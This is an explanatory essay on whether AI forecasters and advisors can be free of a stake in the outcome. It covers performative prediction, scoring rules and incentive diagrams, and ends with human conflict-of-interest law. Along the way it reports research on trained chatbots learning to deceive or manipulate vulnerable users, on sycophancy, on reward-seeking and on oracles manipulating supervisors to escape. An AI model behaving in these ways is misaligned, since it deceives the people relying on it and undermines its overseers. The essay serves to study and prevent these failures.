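# Disinterested AI Advisors and Oracles: When a System That Predicts or Advises Should Have No Stake in the Outcome

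## What it means for an advisor to have no stake

A disinterested advisor has no more to gain from one outcome than from another, though it can still be well informed, careful and concerned with the truth. People expect judges and trustees to be disinterested, and the law often requires it. In AI safety, the idea has come up mostly in proposals for machines that forecast events or answer questions. If such a machine had no reason to favour one future over another, people could perhaps rely on its answers even where they could not check them.

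Suppose a newspaper asks its AI forecaster how likely a certain bank is to suffer a run, a panic in which depositors all try to withdraw their money at once. The newspaper will publish the answer, and readers with accounts at the bank will use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give this example an invented formula for how readers react. Under the formula, the probability of a run is about 25% if the published forecast is 30%, and about 77% if it is 75%. Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% equal the probability of a run that results from publishing them.

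The newspaper could honestly print any of those three numbers, so it has to choose among them on some basis other than truth. The choice matters because the bank's prospects would be very different in each case. If the newspaper's owner had bet against the bank, the newspaper might well print 90%, and nobody who later compared the forecast with events would find a mistake.

The example has become more realistic since 2023. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up runs on deposits, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). AI forecasts have also become accurate enough that people will move their money because of them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per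 question, which could easily be due to chance, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On a separate benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

### Four things that come apart

Someone who asks for an unbiased advisor may have any of four things in mind. A *stake in the outcome* is anything that makes one outcome better than another for the advisor, its owner or its training score. A *stake in accuracy* is a reward that depends on how well the forecast matches what happens. *Loyalty* is a commitment to the user's good. *Honesty* is reporting what one believes, which may be wrong. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a predictor disinterested when it has no stake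 in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They accept that an honest predictor can still be wrong because of thin data, a bad starting assumption or too little computing power.

A car salesman on commission has a stake in the outcome because he earns nothing unless the customer buys, though he may still tell the truth about the gearbox. A retired banker who gives a stranger on a train his opinion of a bank has no stake if he owns no shares in it. This removes one reason to mislead the stranger, but he also loses nothing by being wrong, so he may well answer without much thought. A weather forecaster whose bonus depends on how accurate her forecasts are has a reason to be careful, even though she has no stake in whether it rains and no special loyalty to the farmers who read her forecasts.

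The doctor is loyal to her patient in wanting him to recover, but by the definition above she also has a stake in the outcome, because his recovery is better for her than the alternative. The patient shares that stake and would not want her to lose it. But it does not make her honest, since she may give him a more hopeful prognosis than she believes because she thinks hope will keep him taking his pills. In medicine, the whole purpose of a forecast can also be to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on forecasts that alter what they forecast, gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it. It distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to bring about a particular result.

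A bet can turn a stake in accuracy into a stake in the outcome. A trader deciding how to bet on a bank only needs to predict correctly whether it will fail, but as soon as she bets that it will, she makes money only if it does.

### Who holds the stake

When a human advisor has a stake in the outcome, it is usually their own. An AI advisor's stake can come from its owner, its training process, or any preferences it may have acquired, and one of these can introduce a stake even when the others do not.

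The most familiar holder of a stake is the system's owner. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes start-ups that offer AI forecasts to customers and also trade on their systems' predictions. One of them, FutureSearch, says it is beating the stock market. It let Alexander try its forecaster on whether the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. The founder of another start-up said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Neither firm has an obvious reason to shade a forecast about colds. But a firm that held a position in a bank's shares and published forecasts about that bank would have a reason, because readers' reactions would change the value of its position. Even if its model were unbiased, the firm could run it on twenty banks and publish only the forecasts that suited its positions.

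Training, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to score better, can introduce a stake even if nobody at the company wants anything improper. Developers train many chatbots partly on the judgements of human evaluators, and Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that this rewards an answer for its effect on the evaluator rather than for being true. Training a model to reduce its prediction error can have a similar effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a platform that predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The platform can lower its error by learning what the visitor likes or by steering the visitor towards something easier to predict, and no one can tell from the error alone which of these happened.

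Finally, the model itself might have a stake, if training has left it with something like preferences. A system that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation, which is one of the main worries of Bengio and colleagues. Whether a language model really wants anything is disputed, but a designer can mostly set that question aside, because the system's behaviour is what matters to the newspaper's readers. If its answers keep pushing events towards one result, far more reliably than honest error or chance would explain, then it has a stake for all practical purposes.

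Removing one party's stake does little about the others. Even if the newspaper's owner sold every bank share in the family portfolio, the forecaster's training would still favour alarming numbers if the developers had based it on how many readers each forecast attracts.

### Oracles, and why confinement is not enough

Researchers first approached the problem by restricting what the system could do. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate took place. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They were concerned that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Making sure of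 the goals had turned out to be harder than expected, and limiting the system to answering questions seemed a more modest way to make it safe. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous.

Part of an oracle's danger comes from its goal. The early essay *Dreams of Friendliness* warns that a very powerful system without human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". A system whose goal is to have answered questions correctly has an incentive to get easier questions and to gain more control over whatever the questions are about.

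*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers. A sufficiently skilled oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail its supervisors into releasing it, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would free the oracle and being free would bring it the highest possible reward. They acknowledge that nobody knows how powerful such systems could become or how easily answers alone can manipulate people.

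The escape story depends on a good deal of conjecture, but the smaller claim that answers have effects does not. The newspaper's forecaster has no plan to escape, yet its number still influences what depositors do. Armstrong and O'Rourke count today's news aggregators, which keep their users by feeding them stories that reinforce what they already think, as very weak manipulative oracles.

If an advisor's answers will have effects even when the system is confined, the designer has to ask what the advisor gains from those effects. More recent proposals start with that question. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" trained to explain the world rather than to act in it or please people. They still see a need for protection against self-fulfilling forecasts, such as an election forecast that influences the vote.

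### Paying for accuracy

The obvious way to give a forecaster an incentive to make an effort, and no other incentive, is to reward it for being right, but the choice of formula matters. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and its penalty is the distance between its forecast and what happens, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Its expected penalty is 0.42 if it reports 30% but only 0.30 if it reports 0%, so this formula rewards it for pretending to be certain that it won't rain.

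Squaring the distance fixes this fault. The honest report of 30% now has an expected penalty of 0.21, and every other report has a higher one; 10% and 50%, for example, each have 0.25. A formula is called a *proper scoring rule* if honest reporting maximises the expected score, provided that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. In symbols, if *S*(*p*, *q*) is the expected score for reporting *p* when one believes *q*, the rule is proper when *S*(*q*, *q*) ≥ *S*(*p*, *q*) for every *p* and *q*, and strictly proper when the two sides are equal only if *p* = *q*. Another proper rule scores the forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this score, with its sign reversed, is the loss that developers minimise when they train a language model to predict text.

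A proper scoring rule does not cancel a stake that the forecaster already has. If the penalty is $100 times the squared error, a forecaster who believes 30% but reports 50% loses an extra $4 on average. One who expects to make $10 from the reader's reaction to the higher number still comes out ahead. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses experts who care about the decision that their forecast will inform, such as those in companies that collect predictions internally and base strategy on them. It proposes a class of scoring rules that keep these experts truthful despite their interest.

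The other weak point is the proviso that the advisor doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces it to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. That assumption holds for rain but not for a bank run, which a forecast can help cause.

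A *performative prediction* is a forecast that changes the probability of what it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the subject into machine learning, but economists had worried about it for most of a century. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the economy and so defeat itself. Some forecasts do defeat themselves. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, and drivers then fill it. Other forecasts reinforce themselves by raising the outcome when they are raised. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a toy company that would earn a profit of 6 if nobody made a forecast. Once a forecast is public, the company earns 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 would be correct if it stayed private, but publishing it raises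 the profit to 7.8.

An economic forecast can be accurate even if announcing it changes the outcome, though Morgenstern thought otherwise. There may be a *fixed point*, a forecast that is still correct once it has been announced. For the toy company the fixed point is 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a fixed point always exists when the outcome lies within a bounded range and responds continuously to the forecast. The proof uses a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal.

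The theorem doesn't establish how many such points there are or whether anyone would want them. The toy company has only one, and it is 75% above what the company would have earned without a published forecast. The bank has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the newspaper's forecaster chooses among them and is scored by the squared penalty. Its expected penalty is 0.09 at either 10% or 90%, and 0.24 at 60%. Under performative prediction, this forecaster has a stake in the outcome even though it owns no shares and is rewarded only for accuracy. It scores better when the bank's fate is nearly settled than when it is open, and equally well whether the bank is likely to survive or to collapse.

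Barring every stake would therefore also bar the reward for accuracy, at least in its usual form. It would rule out the doctor and leave us with someone like the retired banker on the train. The practical question is which stakes to bar, in which uses, and by what means. A ban on owning bank shares would remove the newspaper proprietor's stake but not the one created by the scoring rule, which needs a different remedy.

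## How training gives an advisor a stake in the outcome

A designer can often find this kind of stake before training by drawing a diagram of everything the advisor's answer affects and checking whether any of it affects the reward. In the diagram for the newspaper's forecaster, arrows run from the published number to the depositors, from the depositors to the bank, and from the bank's fate to the forecaster's score.

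### Following the arrows

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives exact rules for this kind of drawing, which it calls a *causal influence diagram*. A square represents the system's decision, a diamond its reward, and a circle each other relevant part of the world. An arrow means one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into the square marks something the system knows when it decides. The arrows cannot form a loop.

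One of their examples is a system that chooses a series of posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. On a news site, the square would be the choice of articles and the diamond would be the clicks. Before choosing, the system consults a model of the reader's opinions. One path runs directly from the square to the diamond, because the reader clicks on articles that suit her. Another runs through her opinions, because reading a few articles can change them and so change what she clicks on next. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could gain by showing posts that stir strong feelings.

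A *control incentive* is a reason, created by the reward, for the system to influence some part of the world. The system can have one only if a path leads from its decision, through that part of the world, to the reward. If the designer's diagram of the world is correct, the absence of such a path guarantees that no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. The presence of a path is a reason to look more closely, because at least some choices of numbers would produce it.

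As an invented example of this incentive, suppose the site shows each reader one story a day, either calm or angry. Out of 100 readers, 50 click on a calm story and 45 on an angry one. But an angry story leaves readers restless, and the next day 10 more of them click, whichever story they see. Over two days, the site gets the most clicks by showing the angry story first and the calm one second, which gets 45 + 60 = 105 clicks, against 100 for two calm stories. If the site showed the same two stories but readers began the second day in the mood a calm story would have left them in, the total would drop to 95, because the other 10 clicks came from making readers restless.

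The formal definition uses the same comparison. Let *U* be the reward, *X* the readers' mood, and *X*(*d*) the mood if the system had made decision *d*. There is a control incentive on *X* if, under every policy that maximises the reward, E[*U*(*X*(*d*))] ≠ E[*U*] for some *d*. The left-hand side is the expected reward when *d* changes only the mood.

This definition excludes things the system would gain from controlling but can't influence, such as the opinions a reader held before using it. It also excludes side effects, so an advisor with no stake can still do harm by accident. For example, a recommender might make its readers angrier without gaining anything from their anger, and the diagram would then show no control incentive.

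Not every control incentive needs a remedy. The recommender has an incentive to control clicks, which is why it shows people articles they like. The diagram doesn't show which parts of the world the system may use to earn its reward, so the designer has to decide that. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. They add that it requires the designer to already know the causal relations, and that it works poorly when those relations change over time. In practice, the designer's most likely mistake is probably leaving out an arrow.

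### Incentives that the reward does not show

An arrow is easy to miss when the reward looks harmless. If the news site rewards its recommender only for today's clicks, showing the calm story always earns more reward, because it gets five more clicks than the angry one whatever readers saw yesterday. One would expect this recommender to leave its readers' moods alone.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that the training algorithm matters as well as the reward. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a recommender can change its users' preferences or drive some users away. Losing users would raise its click rate if those who left were the hardest to please.

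Their simplest experiments resemble a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its later self. At each step, one action gives more reward immediately and the other makes the next step more rewarding. The learner's reward counts only the present step, so it should always take the immediate gain. The researchers then added meta-learning, an outer layer of training that adjusts the learners themselves. It ran many learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The learners then sometimes gave up the immediate gain to make the next step more rewarding. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes did this too. In a simulated recommendation service, strong meta-learners improved their performance by changing the users.

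The news site's numbers show how this can happen. A copy of the recommender that always shows calm stories averages 50 clicks a day, and a copy that always shows angry ones averages 55 because its readers arrive restless every morning. Neither copy's own reward counts later clicks, but the outer layer compares their totals and keeps the copy that shows angry stories. A company could build such an outer layer without noticing, by trying several versions of its recommender on separate groups of readers for a month and keeping whichever got the most clicks.

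Other recommenders are designed to look ahead. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to maximise engagement over a long run of recommendations. Such a system gains directly from making its users' preferences easier to satisfy. To test whether a company could foresee this effect before releasing a recommender, the researchers trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how users' preferences would shift under a recommender they had never used. The model predicted these shifts well.

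Their users were simulated, like those of Krueger and colleagues. An experimenter can compare the estimated preferences with a simulated user's true ones, which no platform can do with a real person. But the experiments show what an algorithm will learn to do if users are pliable in the ways the simulation assumes, and don't establish how pliable real readers are.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

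When a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings, the reward depends on how users feel about the answers, so flattery or a comforting falsehood can score as highly as useful advice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users who wanted things like emotional support, help with a booking, or advice on whether to do something unwise. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that brought better feedback. In some runs, only 2% of users were open to manipulation, and the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

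In the diagram's terms, the conversation is an arrow into the square. It gives the model signs of which users are vulnerable, and since good behaviour earns the most from the other 98%, the model scores highest by treating the two groups differently. An inspector who read 50 conversations at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Adding safety training and having another language model filter out bad examples helped in some settings, but in others backfired and left the model with subtler forms of manipulation.

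A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered people, a fault researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

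The cause is harder to isolate in this case than in the experiment, because several things changed at once. The case does show that an advisor's stake in users' feelings matters in a real product, and that a developer can create that stake while trying to give people what they want. When someone asks such a chatbot whether to put her savings into a restaurant, the chatbot scores better if she likes the answer.

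### Systems trained only to predict

Replacing clicks and ratings with a score for accuracy removes these paths. It may remove every other path too if the developer trains the forecaster on records of past events. The usual training method, gradient descent, measures the model's error and adjusts each of its internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the error. The model's predictions can't change whether a bank failed in 2008, so these adjustments can't reward the model for influencing a bank.

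*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) nevertheless lists four routes by which a predictor might come to exploit its influence. One is search, in which a model might consider several possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to. If the search accounted for the depositors' reactions, the newspaper's forecaster would choose 10% or 90% instead of 60%, because they score better.

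Selection by something other than gradient descent can also give an advisor a stake in the outcome, such as the replacement of weak learners in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. Hudson also mentions economic competition. If newspapers drop the forecasting firms with the worst records, the firms that remain may include some whose published forecasts helped cause the outcomes they predicted, even if nobody at those firms planned it.

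A preference could also appear when a model moves from training to use. On historical data, a model that reports its actual estimate and a model that gives whichever forecast will score best produce the same answers and the same errors, because a forecast can't change an event that has already happened. The developer therefore can't tell from the training record which one they have. The two diverge only when the model forecasts future events and takes into account that people will act on its answers. Finally, a preference could arise if developers one day build powerful models without using gradients, because the reassuring argument about gradient descent would no longer apply.

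Hudson offers these as possibilities but doesn't estimate how likely they are. A developer can block the selection route by changing how it chooses among models. The change from training to use is harder to guard against, because the forecaster's accuracy on past events gives no evidence about it. It would help to know which kinds of training tend to produce a model that aims at its score.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

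Some researchers have begun to study that question directly. They call a model *reward-seeking* if it habitually reasons about what will earn it reward and acts accordingly. A model can also earn high reward without representing the reward at all, by learning what to do in each task.

The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study this. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into reward-seeking ones, which involve reasoning about the reward, and those that don't. Whichever kind scores better becomes more common, and each improves with practice at a rate that depends partly on how often the language model uses it. Either can eventually reach a perfect score. On a single task, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts out more skilful and the alternative doesn't catch up too quickly, or if the two start out equally skilful and reward-seeking improves much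 faster.

Training on more kinds of task can favor reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, over tricks that work on only one kind. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all on one kind of task, a trick that works only there can be reinforced in all 10,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each trick can be reinforced in at most 100, while reward-seeking may carry over between tasks and be reinforced in all 10,000. In the essay's calculations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if the training was varied enough. The rarer it was at the start, the more variety it needed. With starting rarity and variety both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it took over and those where it didn't was roughly a straight line.

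This result depends on assumptions that the essay calls unrealistic. One is that when a model gets better at a task without thinking about the reward, its attempts that do think about the reward don't improve. One reader objected that reasoning about reward takes effort, so training shouldn't favour it where it succeeds only by using skills the model needs anyway. In another exchange below the essay, someone pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well from task to task. Varied training should favour whatever is widely useful, and much of that is the sound general reasoning that people want in an advisor.

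In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), van der Weij and colleagues made the argument more general. The Apollo Research paper, written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. They checked the framework against actual training of language models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Apollo Research hopes that developers who can identify the pressure behind a bad trait will be able to address the cause.

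Direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and found that later versions sided more often with what they believed their grader wanted. LessWrong contributor vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Two models are too few to show whether the variety of their training explains the difference, since their training also differed in many other ways.

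If the prediction holds, it is a problem for anyone building an advisor from a general-purpose model. A correct diagram of the forecasting task may show no way for the model to raise its score by influencing the world, yet the model might have learned to look for such ways earlier, while training on programming or customer service. A system trained only on forecasting should face less pressure to learn this, but it would probably know less about the world and forecast worse.

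### Cutting a path, and what it costs

The most direct fix is to stop rewarding the system for effects that occur through the forbidden path. Researchers call a reward that excludes those effects a *path-specific objective*. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method for training a system only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through a part of the world the designer has marked as delicate.

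Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model of the user's preferences estimates whether she would have clicked on each post, so changing her opinions does not increase the recommender's reward. The estimate has to reflect her preferences at the start, before any posts influenced her. One way to get such an estimate is to train the separate model on posts that people saw individually.

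On the invented news site, this gives two calm stories 100 predicted clicks and the angry story followed by the calm one only 95, so the recommender chooses the calm stories. The site loses 5 of the 105 real clicks it could have had over the two days. In the long run, it would lose 5 of every 55.

This can also serve the reader badly. If good reporting has given her a new interest in central banks, the recommender keeps choosing articles based on her old interests. The site could retrain its model of her on recent clicks, but those clicks partly reflect what the recommender has shown her, so it would again have an incentive to change her opinions. And because the recommender still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, it will tend to exploit the prediction model's mistakes. A poor model could leave readers with articles that they neither want nor click on.

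*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) applies a similar idea to hypothetical systems as capable as people. The system works out the best action in an imagined world that differs from the real one in some chosen respect, and then takes that action in the real world. One design lets people correct the system's goals through a terminal and suppresses the system's incentive to manipulate those corrections. The drawback is that the system deliberately plans for the wrong world. For example, a recommender that planned as if its readers never changed would be unprepared when they did.

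Shortening the reward's horizon is simpler, because it requires no model of the reader. Suppose the site values a click tomorrow at a fraction γ of a click today. Showing the angry story loses 5 clicks now and brings in 10γ later, so it increases total reward only if γ is more than one half. At γ = 0 the reward no longer contains this incentive, but it also gives the site no reason to plan ahead for the reader's benefit, for instance by running a plain explanation of interest rates today so that she can follow tomorrow's story about the bank. This would be a serious loss for an advisor on health or education, whose good advice may take months to help.

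A short horizon can also fail, as the population experiments showed. Krueger and colleagues got both meta-learning and Q-learning to pass their tests by moving the learners among several copies of the environment, so that a learner didn't face the conditions it had created. On the news site, this would give the angry copy a different group of readers each morning. It would get five fewer clicks than a calm copy with the same readers, so selection would favour the calm copy. But a recommender that changes readers every day can't learn what each one prefers.

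The remaining option is to let the recommender gain from changing users' preferences but penalise it for doing so. Carroll and colleagues estimated how far a recommender would shift its users' preferences and penalised shifts outside a range they treated as safe. In their simulations, this prevented manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement. In the two-day news site example, a penalty worth more than 5 clicks would be enough to keep the site calm.

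Deciding which changes in preference count as safe is the hard part. One standard Carroll and colleagues consider is how people's preferences would have changed without the recommender. By that standard, the reader's new interest in central banks is as suspect as a new taste for outrage, unless someone at the site decides that only one of them is an improvement. Penalizing all change would be easier to defend as neutral, but it would make the recommender less useful to anyone who reads the news to learn something.

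The same difficulty is worse for a forecaster. The newspaper could score its forecast against what would have happened to the bank if nobody had read it. That would remove the reward for influencing depositors, but the forecast would no longer tell them what they want to know, which is what will happen now that it has been published. None of these fixes would address an influence that the designer had left out of the diagram, such as a payment to the newspaper from a rival bank.

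## What rules for human advisors do about conflicts of interest

Courts and professional bodies dealt with hidden payments of that kind long before AI advisors existed. They call the problem a *conflict of interest*, a situation in which an advisor's other interests could distort the advice, whether or not they do. A rule can forbid the interest, require the advisor to step aside or disclose the interest, or impose a general duty to put the client first.

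### Four remedies

The most direct remedy is to forbid the interest. Many financial advisors charge their clients nothing and live on commissions from the funds they sell, which tempts them to recommend the funds that pay them most. The UK banned these commissions in 2013 (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, draft of *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, 2018).

Judges with a financial stake in a case step aside, which lawyers call *recusal*. Under US federal law, a judge must give up a case if she knows that she, her spouse or a minor child living with her has a financial interest in one of the parties. A single share is enough, whether or not anyone can show that it would sway her, and the parties cannot agree to let her stay. The law can be this strict because another judge can usually take the case. Under the same rule, the newspaper would not publish forecasts about any bank in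 which its owner held a share, and readers would have to find them elsewhere.

Disclosure rules let advisors keep a conflicting interest but require them to tell the client about it. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, introduced rules on auditors' conflicts of interest. According to Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, the rules required audit firms to reveal how much each client paid them and for which services.

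A *duty of loyalty* is broader because it covers conflicts that nobody thought to list in advance, such as a payment from a rival bank. American investment advisors must serve the client's best interest and not put their own ahead of it. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) explains that they must eliminate each conflict or disclose it fully and fairly. The drawback is that somebody has to judge, case by case, whether the advisor fulfilled the duty.

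### A newsletter that traded on its own advice

The leading American case on disclosure is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers. On six occasions in 1960, it bought shares shortly before recommending them as a long-term investment. The price rose within days of each recommendation, and the firm then sold its shares at a profit. It did not tell its subscribers about these trades, and the SEC asked the courts to make it do so.

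The firm had a stake in the effect of its own advice. Suppose it held 1,000 shares at $20 and its recommendation alone would push the price to $22 for a week. It would make $2,000 by selling then, whether or not the company did well over the next ten years. The firm would profit most by recommending whichever share jumped most when 5,000 people heard about it, which might not be the best one for them.

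Two lower courts refused to order disclosure. The appeals court, by five votes to four, required proof of something like false figures, unsound advice or a bribe. The Supreme Court reversed, with one dissent. It read the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as an attempt "to eliminate, or at least to expose" every conflict that might lead an advisor, consciously or unconsciously, to give advice that was not disinterested. The SEC therefore did not have to prove that the firm meant to harm its clients or that any had lost money.

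The firm also argued that its advice was honest because it had believed the advice was sound. The Court held that this did not excuse the firm's silence. Much of the concern behind the Act was about bias that advisors don't notice in themselves, and one leading advisor had told the SEC that he would emphasize subconscious motives. The Court also thought that human motives were too complex to separate, so requiring proof of dishonesty would defeat the purpose of the law.

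Under this mild remedy, the firm could keep trading the shares it recommended if it told subscribers about the trades. The order the SEC requested also covered short sales (bets that a price will fall) made just before the firm recommended selling. A newspaper owner who bet against a bank and then published a forecast giving a 90% chance of a run on it would be doing much the same thing.

The advisory profession had set itself a stricter standard. The Court quoted a code of ethics that allowed advisors to be paid for their advice only through fees charged directly to clients, and told them not to share in clients' profits. A share of the profits gives an advisor a reason to want the client to make money, but it can also reward her for recommending bad risks, because she usually has no share of the losses. Suppose she keeps 20% of any profit and can choose between a safe investment that earns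 $5,000 and a gamble with equal chances of gaining $20,000 or losing $15,000. Choosing the gamble over the safe investment raises her average earnings from $1,000 to $2,000 but lowers the client's average gain from $4,000 to $500.

### When disclosure makes the advice worse

The Supreme Court expected investors who knew about a conflict to take it into account when weighing the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) used jars of coins to test whether people can do this.

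As Cain describes the experiment, 147 students acted as either advisors or estimators. The estimators guessed how much money was in six jars and earned more for closer guesses. They saw each jar for only about ten seconds from about three feet away, so they had good reason to listen to the advisors, who had examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and a note printed under the advice disclosed this to some estimators but not others.

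In an experiment described in *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), advisors suggested values to people estimating the money in jars, which held $18.16 on average. Advisors without a conflict suggested an average of $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Each advisor also gave a private estimate and earned money if it was accurate. The advice exceeded these private estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by more than $7 when it was disclosed. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them with less money and the advisors with more.

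Part of the explanation is that people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to guess too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

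The advisors' behaviour is harder to explain. They may exaggerate because they expect clients to discount their advice, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Loewenstein and colleagues report strong evidence that advisors feel freer to mislead, since people judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. The evidence that advisors exaggerate to offset the expected discount is mixed. Many of those who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group toned it down so that clients would not dismiss it.

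Disclosure can also make clients feel pressured to follow advice they distrust. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two rolls of a die for prizes, one worth more than twice as much on average as the other. Some advisors won a prize only if the chooser took the worse roll. When these advisors recommended the worse roll, 52% of choosers took it if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% did if the advisor had disclosed the conflict. Choosers who knew trusted the advice less but were uncomfortable refusing it, because refusing might look like an accusation. They were less likely to follow it if they could decide in private or had time to think.

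Other experiments, however, have found that disclosure helps when clients can punish biased advisors or get many rounds of feedback. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments with good results often make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying. One could also object that the coin-jar advisors were anonymous students with no reputation to lose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisors who had reputations to protect. They still warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients.

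A second opinion can help, but only under demanding conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave less weight to a conflicted advisor when they heard from an unconflicted one at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Someone with a chatbot open in two windows could easily get two answers at once, but the other conditions are harder to meet because she would have to know who stood to gain from each answer.

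### Advisors who follow their own bad advice

Removing a conflict of interest improves advice only if the conflict was making the advice worse. In 2015 the US president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that ending conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement savings by one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) give a reason to expect a smaller gain. They compared what Canadian financial advisors recommended to clients with how the same advisors invested their own money.

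The data in the 2018 draft came from two large firms and covered more than 4,000 advisors and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisors traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, and preferred expensive funds whose managers try to beat the market. They invested their own savings in the same way, though critics often attribute such recommendations to greed. The advisors' own funds charged an average of 2.43% a year, slightly more than the 2.36% that their clients' funds charged. After fees and an adjustment for risk, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than they would have by tracking the market. For the average client, who had 55,300 Canadian dollars invested, that comes to about 1,660 dollars a year.

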